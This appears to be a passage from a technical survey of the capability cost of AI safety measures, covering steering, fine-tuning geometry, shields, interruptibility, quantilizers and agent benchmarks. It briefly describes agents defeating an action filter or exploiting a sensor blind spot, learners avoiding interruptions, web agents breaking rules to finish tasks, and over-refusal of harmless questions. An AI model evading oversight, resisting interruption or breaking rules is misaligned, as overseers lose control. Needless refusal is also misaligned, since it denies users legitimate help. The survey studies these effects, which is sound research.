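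The closest evidence on shared features comes from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), in which Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues searched five Llama and Qwen models for directions in the weights that affect only safety. They compared each aligned model with its base version and extracted the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful examples and kept only the part of each update along those directions.

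Compared with random directions that retained the same share of the update, the alignment directions gave larger gains in maths accuracy and larger increases in harmfulness. If they had been specific to safety, they should have mattered much more for the harmful training than for the maths. In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. Removing the alignment directions from the update reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping internal activity, sometimes with more overlap than between two sets of harmful prompts.

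This makes a cleanly separate set of safety weights unlikely in these models, which supports the idea that safety training can affect other skills. It doesn't show that those skills get worse. The overlap measure squares the cosines between directions, as $\tau$ does, so it can't distinguish updates that reinforce each other from updates that conflict. It also compares the directions with the largest changes, so it could miss a single refusal direction, which Young's theory depends on, if that direction accounts for little of the total change.

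### Losses without overlap

Young's theory includes only effects proportional to the size of the shift, so it predicts no loss of performance when safety and capability are perpendicular. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) describes a loss that occurs even then. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

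Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1, always misaligned, to +1, always aligned. They assume that steering separates aligned answers from misaligned ones by a margin that grows in proportion to its strength $r$. If the score starts at $b_0$, it then becomes at least

$$\tanh(kr + \operatorname{artanh} b_0)$$

where $k$ depends on the model and the margin. This rises almost in a straight line at first, unless $b_0$ is very close to −1, and flattens as it approaches +1.

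For unrelated questions, steering is assumed to add random noise to the scores from which the model calculates its answer probabilities. The noise raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers others. Because probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, the gains outweigh the losses. Equal shifts of $x$ up and down multiply the wrong answers' weights, before normalisation, by an average of $(e^{x} + e^{-x})/2$, or about $1 + x^2/2$ when $x$ is small. For small shifts, the probability of the correct answer therefore falls by an amount proportional to the square of the steering strength.

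Suppose $k$ is 1 and behaviour starts at −0.5. On an unrelated question, the correct answer starts with probability 0.8 and two wrong answers with 0.1 each. Steering with strength $r$ raises one wrong answer's score by $r$ and lowers the other's by $r$.

| Steering strength | Gain in behaviour score | Fall in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.013 |
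| 1 | 0.92 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.285 |

Doubling the steering strength from 0.2 to 0.4 roughly doubles the behavioural gain and quadruples the loss in performance. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds only half as much gain as raising it from 0 to 1, while the loss nearly quadruples again. The trade-off therefore goes from good to poor as steering gets stronger.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B, steering the base model towards harmless and non-racist answers and the chat version in the opposite direction. Behaviour roughly followed the predicted curve. Accuracy on multiple-choice and coding questions peaked near zero steering and fell roughly quadratically from there. A steering strength of 2.5 changed the behaviour score from negative to positive with a modest loss of helpfulness.

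The fit supports the shapes of the curves more than the theory's exact numbers. Wolf and colleagues needed values of $k$ between 0.5 and 3 to fit the behaviour curves, but their direct measurements inside the model gave 0.1 to 0.4. Their theorem on helpfulness gives only an upper bound, which can start well above the model's real accuracy. With their illustrative settings, the bound starts at 0.94 for a model whose accuracy starts at 0.8. If the noise coefficient is 0.5, the bound drops below 0.8 only at a strength of about 4.9, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any loss at the strength of 2.5 that they used, and the evidence for a quadratic loss at that strength is experimental.

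Safety training may avoid some of this loss. Wolf and colleagues point out that steering takes one large step in a single direction, whereas fine-tuning takes many small steps and does not necessarily create random noise in other skills.

### Adapting a model that is already safe

A company that buys an aligned model and fine-tunes it on legal documents faces the reverse problem. It wants a new capability, and the safety cost is whatever part of that capability it must give up to keep the model safe. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measure the lost alignment from a small change $\delta$ in the model's weights as

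$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the aligned model's output probabilities are to each change in its weights. The formula is the standard approximation to KL divergence for small weight changes. It has no term proportional to $\delta$ because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the weights haven't changed.

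In a model with two weights, $F$ might be 100 for the first, 1 for the second, and zero for the interaction between them. Changing the first weight by 0.1 then produces a loss of 0.5 nats, while changing the second by 0.1 produces 0.005. The changes that stay within a given loss form an ellipse, narrow along the first weight and wide along the second. Batra and colleagues derive how much staying inside this region reduces performance on the new task.

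The formula reportedly explained 99.1% of the variation in lost alignment across 30 tasks on Llama-3-8B. If that loss was measured as a divergence, the result mainly confirms that the changes were small enough for the approximation. The formula also measures distortion rather than safety, so a model that becomes more cautious can score the same as one that becomes less cautious.

The calculation is local, so it may not hold over long training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses fine-tuning that starts out perpendicular to the directions on which safety depends. Curvature can bend the training path towards those directions, so the distance moved along them grows with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with the fourth power of training time. Training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage, and checking the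 direction of the first step would not reveal this.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares two simpler safeguards. One limits the model's loss on a set of safety examples, and the other limits how far its weights can move from the aligned model. In the two-weight example, a distance limit would have to keep both weights within 0.01 of their aligned values to guarantee a loss below 0.005 nats, although the second weight could safely move by 0.1. This suggests why limiting distance can block harmless learning. In the paper's experiments with Llama-2-7B, limiting distance preserved alignment but held back the new capability more than limiting the safety loss did.

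For the first safeguard, they replace the limit with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ and prove that the resulting loss of capability is at most

$$\lambda \sum_{x \text{ in both datasets}} p(x)\, D_{KL}(s_x \,\|\, t_x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the safety data made up of prompt $x$, and $s_x$ and $t_x$ are the target response distributions for the safety data and the task data. The proof compares the trained model with a patchwork model that gives the task response to every task prompt and the safety response to every other prompt. The patchwork has no capability loss, and its only safety loss comes from prompts in both datasets. The trained model minimises the combined loss, so its combined loss is no higher than the patchwork's. If 2% of the safety prompts also appear in the task data, with a divergence of 1.5 nats on each, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the capability loss is at most 0.015 nats.

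If the two datasets have no prompts in common, the bound is zero. This is almost the opposite of Young's account, because the proof assumes that a single network can learn the combined behaviour across both datasets. Under that assumption, shared weights never force a compromise, and the datasets conflict only when the same prompt calls for two different responses.

Chen and colleagues guarantee at least the improvement from one full gradient step under the second safeguard, but their argument does not support this when the permitted distance is too short for that step. If the gradient has length 1 and the curvature constant is 10, the full step has length 0.1 and guarantees an improvement of 0.05. With a permitted distance of 0.02, the same argument guarantees only 0.018.

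The experiments suggest that interference also occurs between prompts that are similar but not identical. The capability loss was smallest when the new task was editing code and larger for general instructions similar to those in the alignment data. Exact duplicates probably can't explain the difference, so the model may have used the same features for similar prompts. However, the alignment data came from Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how well the model retained its training on general instructions, not whether it still refused harmful requests.

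## Agents that act over many steps

The earlier sections covered models that answer separate prompts, where one answer has no effect on the next prompt. An agent that controls a robot or a web browser takes a series of connected actions, so a rule against one action can also affect parts of the task that the rule doesn't cover.

Distortion accumulates over a run, as it does over the tokens of a response. If $s_t$ is the situation, or state, at step $t$, the divergence between complete runs of the constrained and reference agents is

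$$D_{KL}(\text{runs of } \pi \,\|\, \text{runs of } \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it, so its probabilities cancel in the divergence between the constrained agent's runs and the reference agent's. This leaves the divergence between the two agents' action choices, summed over the steps and averaged over the states that the constrained agent visits. Logs of the reference agent's runs can give a misleading estimate because that agent may visit different states. Suppose a rule blocks 1% of the reference agent's action probability at each step and scales up the rest. Over a hundred steps, the divergence reaches 1 nat, and 63% of the reference agent's runs would include a blocked action.

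### Return lost to a constraint

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, causes harm $c(s,a)$ and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, gives later steps less weight. The agent's problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

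The first sum is the return. The safety cost of the limit $d$ is the best return without the limit minus the best return with it. A Lagrange multiplier can turn the limit into a penalty, as it did for single responses.

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine and loses one unit of reward per minute, with no discounting. A busy corridor takes 4 minutes and has a 10% chance of a collision. The lift takes 7 minutes and has a 2% chance, and an outdoor path takes 12 minutes and has no risk of a collision.

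| Limit on collisions per delivery | Best policy | Average minutes | Safety cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor | 4 | 0 |
| 5% | Corridor 37.5%, lift 62.5% | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 2% | Lift | 7 | 3 |
| 1% | Lift 50%, outdoors 50% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | Outdoors | 12 | 8 |

Removing one percentage point of collision risk adds 0.375 minutes until the limit reaches 2%, and 2.5 minutes after that. With a 5% limit, the best policy chooses at random between two routes. If the hospital required the same route every time, the robot would have to use the lift, which would add 1.1 minutes to the delay caused by the limit.

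The loss in performance also depends on when the agent finds out that a rule applies. Suppose the hospital instead forbids the robot to enter the corridor while anyone is in it, which is half the time, and the robot can check only after driving two minutes to the entrance. A robot that still heads for the corridor would average 7.5 minutes, because half its trips would include a four-minute detour before the lift. A robot that plans for the rule would go straight to the lift and take 7 minutes. The rule adds 3 minutes, and failing to plan for it adds another half-minute.

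But an agent that takes a rule into account when planning may also find ways around it. If the robot's sensor misses people when it approaches them from the side, training for speed will favour approaching from the side. In 2018, Saunders and colleagues reported that an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter trained to screen its actions.

A limit on expected harm can miss rare disasters, as it can for single responses. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) instead estimates the whole range of possible returns, so its agent can control the probability of a bad result during exploration.

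### Shields

A shield is a program that stands between an agent and its environment and blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation of a fixed specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training starts. They write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank must never overflow", and combine it with a simplified model of the environment. They then treat the environment as an opponent in a game and find every state from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the opponent does. The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the agent within these states and blocks the rest.

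In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification if the environment fits the model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

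Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the model. If water never flowed in faster than 1 litre per second, the agent could safely open the valve at 96 litres, and the shield would be blocking harmless actions. A shield also blocks actions that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. In the hospital, it would block both the corridor and the lift, which adds 8 minutes to each delivery, whereas a 2% limit on collisions adds only 3. The guarantee fails if the model excludes something dangerous that can happen. With an inflow of 3 litres per second, for example, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow.

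The 2017 experiments, now mainly of historical interest, used small simulated tasks. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent still crashed at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, shielding prevented all violations without changing the score. In the water tank task, agents learned an optimal policy with or without a shield, but learned it sooner with one.

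The shield's design affected performance in a grid world with a moving opponent. When the agent submitted three actions in order of preference and the shield took the first safe one, the agent found the best path, provided it received no penalty for blocked choices. Agents that submitted one action, or received penalties, settled on a worse path. In the grid and driving tasks, violations already reduced the reward, so the policy with the highest reward was probably safe even without a shield. These results therefore provide little evidence of how much a shield reduces reward when breaking the rule would increase it.

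A shield that replaces unsafe actions must also stay in place after training. If the agent receives the reward for the safe substitute, training gives it no incentive to stop choosing the unsafe action, and even a penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a less strict safeguard that permits expected harm up to a budget $d$. A trusted policy can take over at any time. Before each action, the system adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if the agent took the action and the trusted policy then took over. If the total would reach $d$, the trusted policy takes over for the rest of the run. Expected harm stays within the budget because the check at the previous step already allowed for the takeover. The proof also requires the true environment to be among those that the pessimistic estimate covers.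 The safeguard reduces performance by whatever reward the trusted policy misses after it takes over.

### Interruptions that leave no lasting preference

Human operators may also need to stop an agent during training. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, staff then shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If each job counts as one step, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The operators did not want their interruptions to change which job it prefers.

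They call a learning agent safely interruptible if its policy, despite repeated interruptions, tends towards one that would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again. Whether this holds depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, they move the estimate towards different targets:

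$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the new state, even if an interruption forced the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took, so its estimates include the effect of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, updates its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

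They illustrate the difference with two states and $\gamma = 0.5$. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2 it can earn another 1, but an interruption there forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay, and would lose 0.2 if the interruptions stopped. Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, so it still moves and loses at least 0.05 for as long as they continue.

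The guarantee applies only in the limit of endless training, and only in environments with finitely many states where the agent can always get from any state to any other. Interruptions must also sometimes fail, or the agent might never explore enough. On one schedule the proof allows, pressing the stop button at step $t$ fails with probability $1/\ln t$, which is still 7% after a million steps. A smaller constant in the schedule reduces the failure rate, but Orseau and Armstrong don't settle whether the rate can shrink faster in general.

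The definition assumes that the reward function is correct and that interruptions are external to the task. If staff keep stopping the robot because it drives too close to patients, and the reward function doesn't penalise this, a safely interruptible robot will keep doing it. The definition also doesn't suit planned interruptions. A robot that staff switch off every night at two should finish its task or put down what it is carrying first, but an agent that acts as if no interruption will come has no reason to do so.

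### Preserving the ability to reach other goals

Rules and stop buttons require someone to recognise the harm. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), is meant for harms that the designer forgot to specify. It penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, the method compares each action $a$ with a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. With one natural choice of scale, the agent maximises

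$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the hospital robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it waits. It could save 3 minutes by pushing a trolley into a doorway, but that would reduce one of those values to 4. The total change is 6 out of 30, so the penalty is $0.2\lambda$, and the robot leaves the trolley alone if $\lambda$ is above 15.

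The penalty also applies to improvements, so the agent can lose performance by forgoing useful changes as well as damaging ones. If clearing a blocked doorway raised one of the values from 10 to 16 and earned a reward of 3, a robot with $\lambda = 20$ would leave the doorway blocked because the penalty would be 4. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* defends using the absolute value because it helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

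AUP's original theoretical guarantee is weak. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reprints the original abstract, reports a proof that Q-learning converges under AUP, but convergence puts no limit on harm. In 2019 experiments on small grid worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals led to cautious and effective behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* goes further by adjusting $\lambda$ while the agent operates, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows scores other than the $Q_i$, which matters because some harms don't affect the agent's abilities. A robot that sent a patient's records to a stranger could still pursue all three auxiliary goals as well as before, so the original penalty would be zero.

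### Quantilizers

An agent that maximises a flawed objective is prone to reward hacking. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an alternative called the quantilizer. The institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the best fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities.

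This is the base distribution conditioned on being in the top fraction $q$, so if the cut-off doesn't split an action, the divergence from the base distribution is $-\ln q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c$ is any measure of harm that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

The bound holds even for harms nobody has thought of, as long as they are rare under the base distribution. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

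Suppose one base action in a thousand is harmful, and the flawed objective gives that action the highest score. For simplicity, let each action's utility be its percentile in the ranking.

| Fraction q | Expected percentile | KL from base (nats) | Chance of the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 2.3 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 4.6 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 6.9 | 100% |

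Lowering a quantilizer's $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average percentile of its actions by only 4.5 points but makes the harmful action ten times as likely. A quantilizer gives up more performance when good actions are rare. If only one in a million plans from the base distribution works, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks it once in 100,000 attempts on average.

MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The $1/q$ bound applies to a long task if the system samples a complete plan. If it instead samples each action from the better half of the options, a particular sequence of ten actions can become $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely.

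*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization has the best worst-case guarantee when the objective may score actions too high by any amount but too low by at most a fixed amount. If the limit is instead on how much too high the scores can be, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. The full optimisers scored well on those objectives and badly on the real ones, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. The results were mixed when quantilizers were compared with imitating people. With $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer did substantially better than imitation at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at a driving task and at video pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.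 The small number of demonstrations may partly explain the worse results, since the best 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games. The tests are also old and did not involve language models.

### Language-model agents with written policies

Companies usually constrain language-model agents with written instructions, such as "ask before deleting a record". The formal guarantees above don't carry over, because nothing ensures that the agent follows the instructions. Researchers instead measure completion under policy, the share of tasks that an agent finishes without breaking any rule. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) writes it as

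$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i P_i$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the agent completes task $i$ and $P_i$ is 1 if it complies with the policy. It also reports the average of $P_i$ alone, on which an agent that does nothing can score close to 100%.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested three web agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 375 office tasks with 3,057 rules in total. A task counted as complete if any of three attempts succeeded.

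| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Compliant success in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 5% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 3% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 2% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | |

About 38% of completed tasks involved at least one violation. WebVoyager had the smallest gap between the two scores, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to its failure to reach the states where rules apply. A more capable agent may break more rules because it gets further into a task.

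The gap between the two scores measures how often agents complete a task by breaking a rule. It doesn't show how much the rules reduce completion, because both scores come from the same runs, and the agents could see the rules throughout. Suppose an agent completes 40% of tasks without rules and 30% with them, but only 24% without breaking a rule. The rules have reduced completion by 10 points, while the gap between the scores is 6 points. Measuring the reduction would require running the same tasks without the rules. The benchmark also omits the time agents would lose waiting for permission, because a simulated user approves every request automatically.

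Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on those with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents lack robust ways to handle several constraints at once, but independent errors on each rule could produce the same pattern. If plain completion was 24.3% regardless of the number of rules, agents complied on about 75% of the one-rule tasks they completed. If they followed each of five rules at that rate, independently of the others, completion under policy would be about 6%.

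More recent agents complete far more of their tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use tools in business software, and counts a task as a strict success only if the agent meets every requirement, including any prohibitions. The models averaged 82.1% on 390 tasks without explicit prohibitions and 66.8% on 165 tasks with at least one. Every model did worse on the tasks with prohibitions, by 8.8 to 20.0 points.

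On average, agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of the tasks that had them. They failed 33.2% of those tasks, and violations can account for at most 8.8 points of that rate. Agents therefore failed at least 24.4% of the tasks without breaking a prohibition, which is more than the 17.9% failure rate on tasks that had none. Excessive caution could explain the difference, but the two sets contain different tasks, and those with prohibitions may be harder. *CRM-Agent-Bench* does not claim a causal trade-off between safety and usefulness.

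## Experiments that measure lost capability

A before-and-after experiment, unlike *CRM-Agent-Bench*, keeps the tasks fixed and changes the model. Researchers record a model's scores on tests of maths or science, train it further on safety data, and run the same tests again. They also check how often each version gives harmful answers. The fall in test scores is their estimate of how much capability the safety training removed.

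An estimate made by comparing a model before and after safety training includes every effect of the extra training. A thousand new examples on any subject can change how long a model works on a problem or how it formats its answers. To separate the effect of safety from the effect of more training, researchers need a second copy of the model trained for just as long on ordinary data, but few studies include one.

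The formula for the loss can also introduce a bias. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

$$\text{tax} = \max(0,\ \text{score before} - \text{score after})$$

which counts every gain as zero. If safety training had no effect and chance moved each score up or down by 2 points, the average tax under this definition would be 1 point.

### Early results from RLHF

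OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported that RLHF lowered the model's scores on several public language tests, and that mixing pretraining data into the RLHF updates reduced these losses. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* notes that replaying old data in this way takes more computing.

In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of many sizes to be helpful and harmless. The small models did worse on standard tests afterwards, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave nearly the same average exam score for the model before and after RLHF. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2024) found that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better balance between aligning the model and keeping the skills it had before RLHF than the other methods tested.

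These results concern alignment as a whole, so gains from learning to be helpful could hide a loss from the safety examples.

### Large losses in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of safety training. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They trained one version on SafeChain, a dataset in which the model reasons at length about a harmful request, and the other on DirectRefusal, which pairs every harmful question with the same short reasoning and a refusal.

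They tested each version on AIME24 (30 problems from a maths competition), GPQA (science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (500 maths problems). The harm score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
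| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

The paper's average losses of 7.09% and 30.91% are in percentage points, and equal 11% and 49% of the original accuracy. The averages also give each AIME problem far more weight than a MATH500 problem. If every question counted equally, the losses would be 5.2 and 36.8 points.

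Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal, using eight GPUs, left the model less accurate than the Qwen model had been before it learned to reason. It also made the model much safer than SafeChain did. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 0.24 points for each point it took off the harm score, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 0.52. The two datasets differ in more than their strength, so the higher figure may not mean that each further gain in safety takes away more accuracy. A model that sees the same short reasoning a thousand times may learn to think briefly about everything, including maths. If so, much of the loss comes from the form of the examples, and the model might still be able to solve the problems if prompted to work through them.

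Results from two more reasoning models built on the same Qwen model suggest that part of the loss is avoidable. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score from 49.49% to 41.41% without making it safer, as its harm score rose from 29.5 to 30.5. The other, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, lost only 1.01 points, or two questions out of 198, while its harm score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. SafeChain's text came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar text does less damage. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points.

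Huang and colleagues failed to reproduce the improvement in reasoning that SafeChain's developers had reported on some tests. Their harm score also depends on what counts as harmful. In one of their examples, the question is what the "f word" is in Spanish, and the correct answer carries the labels "hate speech" and "offensive language". Refusing that question lowers the harm score but would deny a language student a reasonable answer.

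### Varying the strength of alignment

Comparing two datasets doesn't show how the loss grows as training moves a model further. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, describe a dial for this. Let $\pi_1$ be an aligned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before alignment. A model aligned with strength $s$ is

$$\pi_s(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{s}$$

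A strength of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the aligned one, and 2 moves the same distance again in the same direction. For a model trained to the RLHF optimum, setting the strength to $s$ has the same effect as dividing the weight of the KL penalty by $s$. Suppose the original model gives one of two possible replies with probability 0.2 and the aligned model gives it with probability 0.5. The odds of that reply are 1 to 4 at strength 0 and 1 to 1 at strength 1. Each unit of strength multiplies the odds by 4, so at strength 2 they are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

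In practice, the system mixes the two models' scores token by token, which only approximates the formula. Zhu and colleagues put both models into one network by adding a single trainable layer at the bottom. They trained that layer on preference comparisons with DPO and tested the result as a chat assistant. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Strength | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench, first reply | MT-Bench, second reply |
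|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.42 | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 14.19 | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 25.74 | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 30.69 | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 30.99 | 8.51 | 5.58 |

AlpacaEval 2 automatically compares a model's answers with another model's, here adjusting for length, and MT-Bench scores a first reply and a second reply to a follow-up question. As strength increased, first replies kept improving. Second replies improved up to a strength of 0.5 but then got worse, falling below their original score by a strength of 1, a loss that tests using only single questions would have missed.

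The method probably caused most of that loss. When Zhu and colleagues instead mixed two complete models at a strength of 2, the second reply scored 8.28. With the added layer, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model also did better on second replies at a strength of 2 than at 0. The training aimed at better conversation rather than refusals, so these figures are not direct evidence about safety, but they show that the way a developer applies alignment can cause a growing loss.

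### Training on the model's own words

If unfamiliar text causes the damage, rewriting the safety data in the model's own style should prevent it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*. They had the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, but kept the original text if the rewrite was too long or commented on the task. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original data and another on the rewritten data, with identical settings.

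The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning tests and the average rate of safe responses on three safety tests. Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8% for accuracy and 38.3% for safety.

| Safety data | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
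| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The R1-ACT result is the most informative because safety was nearly the same in both versions. They had identical scores on three safety tests and gave harmful answers to 40.0% and 39.9% of prompts on a fourth. Rewriting cut the accuracy loss from 36.7 points to 15.5, so at least 58% of the original loss was unnecessary for that level of safety.

Rewriting DirectRefusal produced a larger recovery but made the model less safe. In a test using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.2% to 8.8%. With STAR-1, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. Unfamiliar text therefore explains much of the damage from the other two datasets but little of the damage from STAR-1.

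Some of the apparent loss of reasoning may come from unfinished or wrongly formatted answers. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would score at least 10%. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give its answer in the expected form or to finish within the 5,000 tokens that Xie and colleagues allowed.

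The results for STAR-1 also suggest that the dataset alone does little to determine the performance loss. Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17.1 points here. Sun and colleagues measured a loss of 4.0 points after using it on a DeepSeek model of about the same size, and Lee and colleagues, whose work on self-generated safety data appears earlier, found no loss in a small Qwen3 model. The three groups used different tests and training settings, so no single number describes the loss from STAR-1.

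Xie and colleagues also report that as few as ten examples produced effective refusals. If that holds for other models, much of the damage from a thousand examples comes after the model has learned to refuse.

### Keeping safety updates away from other skills

Another explanation is that safety training pushes the weights in directions that harm other skills, as the geometric models suggest. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* measures those directions during training. Every few steps, it takes small samples of general data, such as questions that test helpfulness and truthfulness, and calculates which changes to the weights would affect performance on them. It then removes those changes from each safety update.

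SAVeR² uses a more selective version, which removes only the part of a safety update that would make a capability such as maths worse. Suppose an update would move the weights by 3 units in the direction that improves maths and by 1 unit in an unrelated direction. The first method removes the 3 units, although they would have helped. SAVeR² keeps them, and would remove them only if they pointed the other way.

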